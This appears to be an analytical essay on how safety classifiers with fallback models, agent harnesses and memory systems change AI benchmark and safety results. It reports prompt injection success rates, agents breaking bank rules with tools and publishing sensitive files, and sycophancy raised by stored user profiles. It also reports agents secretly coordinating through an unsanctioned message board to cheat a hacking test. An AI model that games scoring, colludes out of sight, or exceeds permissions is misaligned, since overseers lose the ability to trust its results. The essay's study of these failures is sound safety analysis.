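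The June models allow a rougher check of whether classifiers divert typical tasks. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 88.0, Fable 5 at 84.3 and Opus 4.8 at 82.7, crediting Anthropic's system card. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, a secondary source, puts the share diverted at about 20.9%. If the diverted tasks were typical, Fable 5 would be expected to score $0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7$, or 86.9, which is 2.6 points above its measured score. To match the measured score, Opus 4.8 would have to trail Mythos 5 by about 18 points on the diverted tasks, compared with about five on the whole test. Some of this difference may be noise, but it is what one would expect if the classifier tends to divert tasks where the stronger model's advantage is largest, or if handing over a half-finished task itself hurts performance.

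### The July collapse

When Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, its score on the debugging suite of BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) explains that only three of the run's twelve tasks reached Fable 5. The classifier diverted the other nine to another model, and the benchmark counted each as zero. Many users thought that Anthropic had made Fable 5 stupider, and this drop was the most dramatic evidence for that view.

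The arithmetic mostly supports this. With $f = 0.75$ and a fallback rate of zero, a model that still scores 86.2 on the tasks it sees ends up with $0.25 \times 86.2$, or 21.6. The reported 25.9 is slightly higher than this account can explain, because even three perfect scores and nine zeros would average only 25. Perhaps a diverted task got partial credit, or the tasks don't all count equally. Still, nine automatic zeros would cause a drop of about 60 points without any loss of ability in the weights.

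APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering work, provides a better before-and-after comparison. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported scores of 65.5% for Fable 5, plus or minus 6.2 points, and 45.3% for Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported a score of 54.8% for it. The drop of 10.7 points is about half the 20.2-point gap between the two models in June, so if the newly diverted tasks were typical, the new classifier sent about half the benchmark to Opus 4.8.

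Almost all of the loss came from the half of the test on debugging, which involves diagnosing faults from the records of a running system. The score there fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on building and connecting systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On Mercor's separate benchmark of professional services work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A general decline in the model would have shown up in all three scores, but the large drop was only in debugging, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests.

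### Whose score is it?

Testers have to decide how to count a diverted task, and that choice can affect the score more than the model does. Vals AI published Fable 5's results both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% and ranked second when answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, counted. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The 37.62-point difference means that Opus 4.8 gave about two-fifths of the correct answers included in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed the score by less than a quarter of a point.

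ProgramBench is a more extreme case. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. BestHub reports that Fable 5 refused all 200 and still ranked first, presumably because the fallback's work counted as its own. With $f = 1$, the first term of the formula is zero and the score measures only the fallback.

Even careful testers can publish inconsistent numbers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the fallback took part, for an overall rate of 22.0%. That overall rate implies that the fallback took part in about 15% of the tasks, but the testers reported about 35%, which would give an overall rate of 21.0%. They may have counted refusals for one figure and completed handovers for another.

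Diversion to a fallback model doesn't always lower a score. On Toolathlon, a test of office-style tool use, the fallback was involved in 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and classifiers ended another four, which Anthropic counted as failures. Opus 4.8 running alone with the classifiers off scores 79.9% on this test, slightly better than Fable 5.1's 77.8%, so the handovers may have helped.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* is pessimistic about both kinds of score. It argues that a score without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and that a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes the classifiers. Both points are true, but they are reasons to publish both scores rather than neither. The first matters to people worried about stolen weights or failed safeguards, and the second matters to customers. Publishing $f$ as well would show readers how much of the second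 score comes from the fallback model.

### When the fallback is less aligned

The same formula applies to bad behavior. If the fallback model misbehaves more often than the main model, diverting requests to it raises the system's rate of bad behavior, even though diversion is supposed to be a safeguard.

Anthropic tested this with its automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model puts another through simulated scenarios and looks for misconduct such as deception or cooperation with misuse. The audit scored each model on every kind of behavior, averaging over about 720 investigations per model. Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and its fallbacks, which were Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. Mythos 5.1 ran with every classifier except the cyber ones and with no fallback, so a classifier could stop a conversation but not switch it to another model.

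Fable 5.1 came out slightly worse on several measures, including the overall score for misaligned behavior. Anthropic had seen the same thing with Opus 5. This happens because the classifiers send the older model some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, and the older model answers some of them. In these cases the classifier adds a failure by replacing a refusal with an answer.

Mythos 5.1 also had classifiers that could block it, so this comparison mostly shows the difference between switching models and stopping the conversation, rather than between a system with a fallback and a bare model. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on forbidden cyberattack help because its cyber classifiers were off. The differences are small, and the 720 investigations here leave more room for noise than the standard audit's about 4,100 per model.

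Anthropic replies that the fallback model is also less capable of doing harm. At scores this low, it argues, measures such as cooperation with misuse mainly record whether a model will give slight help, not how dangerous that help is. This is a reasonable defense, because harm depends on severity as well as frequency. If the strong model helps with 1% of flagged requests and the weak one with 3%, but the weak model's help is a tenth as useful to an attacker, then diverting requests to the weak model triples the rate of bad answers but cuts the expected harm by 70%. The one-tenth figure is invented, and Anthropic hasn't published a real one.

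### When someone else attacks the user

That defense is much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the hidden text tells the agent to forward a user's private messages, a weaker model can do so as well as a strong one.

In September, Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests with fallbacks enabled for the first time. Some of the attacks came from the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table leaves out the extra safeguards Anthropic has built specifically against prompt injection. Rates marked "about" are the successes Anthropic reports divided by the share of attempts each model handled.

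| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded after fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection of past attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, Shade attacker | 95% | 9.77% | None of 369 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | about 64% | about 89% | None of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

The first Shade test provides a check on the formula. Since no attack succeeded on Fable 5.1 directly, the system's rate should be 95% of 9.77%, or 9.28%. Anthropic measured 9.26%. The result published under Fable 5.1's name therefore almost entirely reflected Opus 4.8's behavior. Only 0.3% of the attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that never fell back in this test.

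paddo concludes that the weakest link in the combined system is the safety mechanism itself. On the coding and browsing results, that's hard to dispute. But the comparison between the two models isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan trained its Shade attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, a close relative of the fallback. The attacks may simply fit older models better. In the collection of past attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked across many different models, the fallback did no worse than Fable 5.1, although so few attacks succeeded against either that a difference would have been hard to see. The diverted requests also weren't a random sample, and nobody has reported how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

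It may not matter much to a user that a failure came from the fallback model rather than the newer one. Real attackers have also had longer to practice on older models, and a fallback keeps such a model in service under a newer model's name.

Anthropic's prompt injection probes, another type of classifier, can prevent some of these attacks by inspecting tool results before the model acts on them. They cut the attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% against the first Shade attacker and from 56.87% to 12.80% against the stronger one, a reduction of just under 78% in each case. Anthropic says it's working on how its classifiers interact. It could also stop a flagged agent instead of handing its task to an older model. That would bring $R_{\text{fallback}}$ to zero for attacks, but it would also leave the user's legitimate work unfinished.

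## Do tools and agent harnesses make a model more or less safe?

Prompts and classifiers mostly affect which answers a user receives, while a harness affects how the work gets done: it can split a request into pieces, call the model dozens of times, and let it edit files or send money. Studies that keep the model and change the harness seem to give conflicting results on how much this matters. In a large test of question answering, two of three harnesses made almost no difference on average. In a test of coding agents, the same model caused harm on 28% of tasks in one harness and 77% in another.

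### The same questions through three harnesses

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models the same questions, both directly and through three harnesses. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it hard to pick out a striking result afterwards. The main study has 60,112 scored answers.

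The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, often with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, users describe themselves and their views and then ask for the model's opinion. These three are multiple choice. The fourth benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and tests whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

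| Setup | What happens to a question | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The model answers once | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | The model drafts an answer, a second copy criticizes it, and the first copy may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the results | 68.6% | −7.3 |

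The changes come from unrounded figures. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as practically equal. ReAct and the multi-agent harness fall within that margin, but map-reduce's drop of 7.3 points is well outside it. That drop amounts to about one extra failure for every 14 questions ($1/0.073 = 13.7$).

That average combines benchmarks that moved in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal test score by 8.4 points. But three-quarters of the requests in the refusal test are harmless ones that the model should answer, so a harness can raise the score by making the model refuse less. Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

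Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the map-reduce drop is smaller but still 5.6 points.

### How map-reduce lost the question

Much of the drop occurred because the model usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. Gringras recorded 423 of the calls that answer sub-questions and found signs of answer options in only eight, although half of the original questions had them. The final call received the whole question, but it had to choose an option using notes from earlier calls that usually hadn't included the options.

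To check this, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 safely when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, which recovers $(186-157)/(189-157)$, or 91%, of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain most of the loss for Opus 4.6, DeepSeek and Mistral, but something else must explain it for Llama 4.

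Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the lower scores under map-reduce. Asking five models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce also isn't always this damaging. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a version in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's.

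People rarely send their assistants multiple-choice questions, so few users would run into this exact fault. I still expect the underlying problem to turn up elsewhere, because a harness that splits a task can separate a request from the context that shows whether it is dangerous. For example, a worker might receive only the instruction "write a script that copies these files", without the information that the files belong to someone else, though Gringras didn't test cases like this.

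### What the averages hide

The format of a question affects the score even without a harness. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy test. These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are much larger than the average effect of ReAct or the critic. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 on multiple choice to Opus 4.6 on open-ended questions.

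A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the grading. Removing the options raised scores here but lowered them under map-reduce, because a map-reduce run still has to end by picking one of the options.

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in results each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% and the type of harness only 0.5%. The harness figure is small partly because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so nearly all the variation is between individual answers. Differences among the four pooled rates in the table account for only about 0.4% of the variation, even though they include the 7-point drop, which means an extra failure in about every 14 questions.

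The average also hides large differences between models on sycophancy. Across five models, map-reduce changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by an average of 0.4 points. But the share fell 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in them for half of the items, and Llama 4 for a quarter. Both models were far more sycophantic on those items, but this is only a correlation. Llama 4's score may have risen just because the harness made its answers more random, which would make a model that agrees with the user 89% of the time look more independent.

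Some of a harness's apparent effect comes from the wording of its prompts. The critic in the multi-agent harness is instructed to look for biased answers, among other faults. With the critic in place, accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistent the review instructions were. The most insistent warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Equally insistent warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six.

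### When the model can do damage

None of these harnesses gave the model a way to harm anything. The ReAct tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as agents that could do harm, using 212 software tasks, each with its own files and services and a built-in danger. In one task, a tool's documentation tells the agent to send it all the system's settings, which include passwords. Programs then check what happened, for instance whether a planted password reached the tool's server.

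Every task has a harmless twin that needs similar skills. A task counts toward the score only if the model completes the twin in all four attempts in the same harness, so an agent can't look safe just by being incompetent. The model then fails the task if it causes the harm in any of four runs. The full experiment included 86,496 runs across 51 combinations of model and harness. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks on which each one caused harm.

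| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | not tested | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | not tested | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 |

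Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, and Mini-SWE-agent is a very simple harness. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a failure rate of 77.0% in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. It completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both harnesses, so a difference in competence doesn't explain the gap. Moving the model from Codex to Mini-SWE-agent removes $(77.0-28.4)/77.0$, or 63%, of the failures.

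That gap would matter to anyone choosing a model. GLM-5.3 looks as safe as Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent, but in Codex only the two Qwen3.5 models do worse than GLM-5.3.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for stronger models. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest, caused harm on at least 89% of tasks in every harness, so the harness could make little difference. Stronger models more often caused harm on a task in one harness but not in another. The pattern is less clear in the overall harm rates, which varied across harnesses by 7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 for Qwen3.5-4B and 49 for GLM-5.3, by far the widest range.

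### Instructions to keep going

Feng and colleagues found that one likely reason for some of the failures in Codex is the instruction in its system prompt to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction.

In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would expose sensitive customer data, and it raised the option of pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and a setting that ruled out asking for approval, and published the files. In another run in the same harness, the model wrote that the instruction was about finishing tasks, not overriding safety judgments, and it stopped.

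This line can't be the full explanation, because Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max did only 3 to 5 points worse in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses also use different settings for the amount of reasoning and the randomness of the output, so the table's columns differ in several ways at once. Deleting the line from Codex's prompt and rerunning the tasks would show how much it matters to GLM-5.3.

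Feng and colleagues also disabled the harnesses' main protections so that the agents could work unattended. They turned off Claude Code's permission checks, Codex's approvals, and Codex's sandbox, which normally limits what the agent can reach, and ran everything inside disposable containers instead. A developer who reviews risky commands before approving them would presumably see less harm, but the study doesn't show how much less. This is a big gap, because permissions are the part of a harness most obviously meant for safety.

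A harness can also lower the harm rate by interfering with ordinary work. Bisconti and colleagues moved four models from their own simple harness into others and counted how often the agent left an office file in an unsafe state. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness, but the agent had almost stopped editing files, even for harmless requests. A score that combines safety with usefulness fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 20.5% to 24.4% in Claude Code, where it also made more of the harmless edits. That rise amounts to about six extra failures in 156 cases and could easily be chance.

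### Refusing in words, acting with tools

All of those comparisons are between harnesses. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares a model that can only talk with the same model when it can act. It tests two fairly old open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The bank's rules cap each transfer at $1,000 and forbid splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. The users aren't attackers. Some describe the transfer as an internal correction, some add arithmetic, and others claim authority or plead an emergency.

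Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 85% of the ambiguous cases, 82% of the cases involving arithmetic, and even 63% of the plain cases. When asked to move $2,000, the text-only model replied that this was over the limit, while the model with the tool sent $1,000 twice.

According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results section, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice without tools in up to 18% of cases. With tools, its violation rate rose to 76% in ambiguous cases but stayed at zero in plain cases and at 18% in emergencies.

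Comparing these rates directly is also a little unfair, because a model with no transfer tool can't move the money whatever it says, and the researchers can only grade its words. Still, a jump from 0% to 85% is too large for the difference in grading alone to explain. At the very least, a correct refusal in a chat window is weak evidence about what the same weights will do with a tool.

Feng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's correct judgment didn't prevent harm. The agent suspected that a program supplied with its task would create junk files. It tested the program on copied files in a temporary folder, saw nothing wrong there, and still declined to use it on the real ones. A chatbot asked only whether to trust the program would have passed with that judgment. But during the agent's test, the program had written ten junk files to the real workspace, because running it on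 copies didn't limit where it could write.

### Attempts that a guardrail hides

Yu and colleagues ran the bank in two versions, one that let forbidden transfers go through and one that blocked them. They report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases and completed them in 41%. They conclude that a guardrail can make an agent look safe while it keeps trying to break the rules.

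The conclusion is right, but I don't think the paper interprets the two percentages quite correctly. If nothing blocked the transfers in the permissive version, there is no obvious reason for half of the attempts there to fail. A simpler reading fits the numbers exactly. Each version had 50 cases of this type. If the model tried to break the rules in 41 cases in each version, it made 82 attempts in 100 cases, and only the 41 in the permissive version could succeed. On that reading, blocking prevented every forbidden transfer but didn't reduce the number of attempts.

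This matters when judging a model's weights by a product's behavior. A bank whose software blocks every oversized transfer will see none go through. The 82% appears only in the log of blocked requests, and people without access to that log will see it only once someone connects the same model to a tool without the block.

Whether a study counts unsafe attempts or actual damage can reverse its ranking of models. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with a real browser, command line, file system and chat tool. An AI judge read each whole run for unsafe attempts, and a program checked whether the damage was there at the end. The rates from both methods cover only the runs in which the agent reached the risky part of the task.

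According to the AI judge, o3-mini was the least safe model, with unsafe behavior in 73% of those runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest at 49%. According to the program, o3-mini caused damage in only 32%, level with the best models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was still at 49%. A plausible reason is that o3-mini tried some harmful tasks but failed to complete them, since it completed only 17% of all tasks correctly, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.

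Neither method is very accurate. When two people reviewed a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o, they called 72% unsafe, twice the AI judge's 36%. The study also can't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from the harness, because every model ran in the same one, OpenHands, with no bare-model comparison. It does show that agents often fail when nobody is asking for anything bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in about 30% of tasks with a malicious user and 86% of those with a harmless request. In one harmless task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a shared codebase, a kind of mistake that training a model to refuse bad requests does little to prevent.

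### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement is about averaging. Gringras leads with figures that pool all the models, whereas the most striking results from Feng and colleagues concern single models. Feng and colleagues ran all 11 models in three of their harnesses, and a simple average of the harm rates is 57.0% for Mini-SWE-agent, 55.2% for Pi and 54.0% for OpenCode. The choice of harness hardly seems to matter for coding agents either when the models are pooled, but GLM-5.3's harm rate ranges from 28.4% to 45.5% across the same three harnesses.

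In Gringras's study, too, the average changes are near zero, but some individual scores changed a lot. The critic lowered GPT-5.2's score on BBQ by 11.9 points and raised DeepSeek's on TruthfulQA by 9.7. Both studies are consistent with harnesses having little effect on average but a large effect on some models, in a direction that is hard to predict.

But averaging doesn't explain everything. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model in both studies. In Gringras's study, ReAct and the critic each changed its overall score by 2 points or less. In the coding tasks, its harm rate ranged from 50.8% in OpenCode to 65.2% in Mini-SWE-agent. The weights are presumably the same, so the difference has to come from the harnesses, the tasks or the scoring.

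I suspect most of the difference comes from having the model take actions rather than answer questions. Runs in the coding study averaged nearly 15 rounds, and the harness controlled what the model could see and do in each one. A multiple-choice question takes one answer, or a handful of calls at most.

Scoring probably matters less for this gap. Counting a task as failed if any of four runs caused harm raises the rate from 46.0% to 55.0% across all combinations. But the same programs checked the results in every harness, so the differences between harnesses can't have come from a grader being fooled by an agent's writing style.

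That kind of error is a danger in studies that grade text. Gringras found that using a simple keyword check for refusals instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four out of five secondary findings. Agents write down a lot of reasoning, which a keyword check can mistake for partial compliance. The keyword check showed an apparent leak of information in 39.3% of sub-calls, compared with 4.4% when the AI judge scored them.

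Differences between models are larger still. In Mini-SWE-agent alone, harm rates range from 19.8% to 97.7%. So the weights probably matter more than the harness for most choices a developer faces, and a model's harm rate in one harness is a reasonable first guess at its rate in another. But that guess can be badly wrong, as it was for GLM-5.3, whose harm rate nearly tripled in Codex. It would have been hard to predict which model this would happen to.

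### Agents that affect one another

These studies all treat each run as separate from the others. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, in an incident investigated by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, summarizes the findings. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking ability in separate sandboxes. They were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated through what METR's report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026) calls an unsanctioned "message board". Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it.

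Testing one agent at a time can't measure the effect of letting agents share what they find, even if the test is repeated 1,200 times. Suppose an agent working alone finds a way to cheat once in 1,000 runs. A standard evaluation would report a rate of 0.1%. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70%, and the other 1,199 would most likely carry on as before. If the agents share a message board, the chance of a discovery is at least as high, and every agent can then use the same cheat.

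The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the problem doesn't depend on it. In terms of model, harness and environment, the other agents had become part of each agent's environment, so a test that leaves them out tests a different system.

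## What do memory and long conversations change?

Most safety tests also leave out the user's history with the assistant. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have told it a lot about their work and health. A product with memory passes some of this to the model, and a long conversation adds more. Both change the model's input, so its answers can change while the weights stay the same.

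### How a product remembers a user

A bare model remembers nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product adds its stored notes to the model's input. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest design as

$$p = [\,M_u \parallel q\,]$$

Here $M_u$ is the set of stored notes about user $u$, $q$ is the new question, and $\parallel$ means the software joins the two texts into one input, $p$. If $M_u$ contains "User is vegetarian" and $q$ is a request for a dinner recipe, the model receives both. The notes usually go into the system prompt at the start of a conversation.

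ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which grew mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that a background process has also written notes from past chats since April 2025, and that a rebuilt version began to replace the older system in June 2026. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. It selects whatever seems relevant to a response. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details.

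Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves notes by topic during a chat and can search old chats with a tool, so some information from earlier chats enters the model's input partway through a conversation. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics.

Much of what these systems store is personal, and users rarely ask them to store it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and 52% of all entries contained psychological insights about the user.

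### Advice that is safe for only some users

The right answer to a question can depend on who is asking. Advice to put all spare cash toward a debt may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) measured how much a test misses when it ignores who is asking.

Researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile.

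For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge knew their circumstances. For users of medium vulnerability, it fell by about one point on health and hardly changed on finance. For the least vulnerable users, the score given without that knowledge was about right or slightly too cautious.

The answers were identical in both conditions, so this experiment shows that anonymous tests overrate the safety of advice to vulnerable people. To find out what a model would say if it knew more, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who didn't know the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing the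 ones users said they would mention, probably because the two lists were very similar.

No human experts checked the judge's scores, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. Kempermann and colleagues didn't test product memory, but their second experiment suggests that it could make advice somewhat safer by supplying facts that a user wouldn't think to repeat. Claude doesn't store health information by default, which protects privacy but leaves out some of the facts that would help most.

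### Adding a profile or a chat history

A model can also infer from personal information what the user would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot that ran GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from posts on a Reddit forum, where members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

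Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
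| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chat history it came from, which ran to tens of thousands of words. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so some of the difference may come from that instruction, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

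*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a larger test with invented users. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that the model shouldn't simply accept. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

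The average is much smaller than the largest effects Jain and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and definitions of sycophancy, and a request for reassurance after a quarrel may be unusually likely to elicit flattery. Real students may also reveal more about themselves than an invented one-paragraph description includes.

The profile's position in the input also mattered. The increase over the baseline shrank to 2.42 points when 32,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of conversation about math, science and coding came between the profile and the question. A product that puts its notes at the start of a chat may therefore produce the most sycophancy on the first question, while one that retrieves notes just before each answer could maintain the effect.

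The content of a memory also matters. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examined which news outlets six models cite. An irrelevant memory about houseplants produced no detectable change, while some memories about matters such as the user's politics or preferred outlets shifted results by about 35 points compared with the houseplant memory.

PersistBench reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on its sycophancy questions. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. The 97% therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but not how often users run into it.

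### The weights or the memory system?

These results have two possible explanations. The model itself may respond badly to personal information, in which case anyone with an open-weight model can reproduce the problem by pasting in a profile. Or the product may store the wrong information, a problem outsiders can't reproduce without the product's code and data.

Separating the two requires keeping the model and the earlier conversation the same while changing the memory system. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recalling Too Well* with five models and three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant replies. They then gave the model a question on which that misconception favors a wrong answer, along with either the whole conversation or only the notes that a memory system had extracted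 from it.

Their measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without any context:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(\text{chooses the user's wrong answer} \mid \text{was right without context})$$

The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
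| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, replacing the conversation with Mem0's notes made GPT-5.2 about seven times as sycophantic, although the notes averaged only 47 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect on science and medicine questions was small in absolute terms, perhaps because a model has better grounds for rejecting a false fact than an unusual moral view. Some of the moral answers may also be attempts to apply the user's values, which a user might want, though the questions came from a collection that excluded controversial norms.

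Mem0's notes caused trouble mainly because they seem to have recorded what the user believed and left out the assistant's side of the conversation. Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had challenged it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had then accepted the correction.

The instructions around the notes matter as well. Bensal and colleagues swapped the content and the surrounding prompt separately, with these rates of sycophancy on the moral questions:

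| Content | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Under the minimal prompt, giving the model notes instead of the whole conversation adds 15.1 points. When the model has the whole conversation, switching from the minimal prompt to the memory system's prompt adds 8.8 points. This supports the suspicion that part of the profile effect in the student experiment came from the instruction to personalize.

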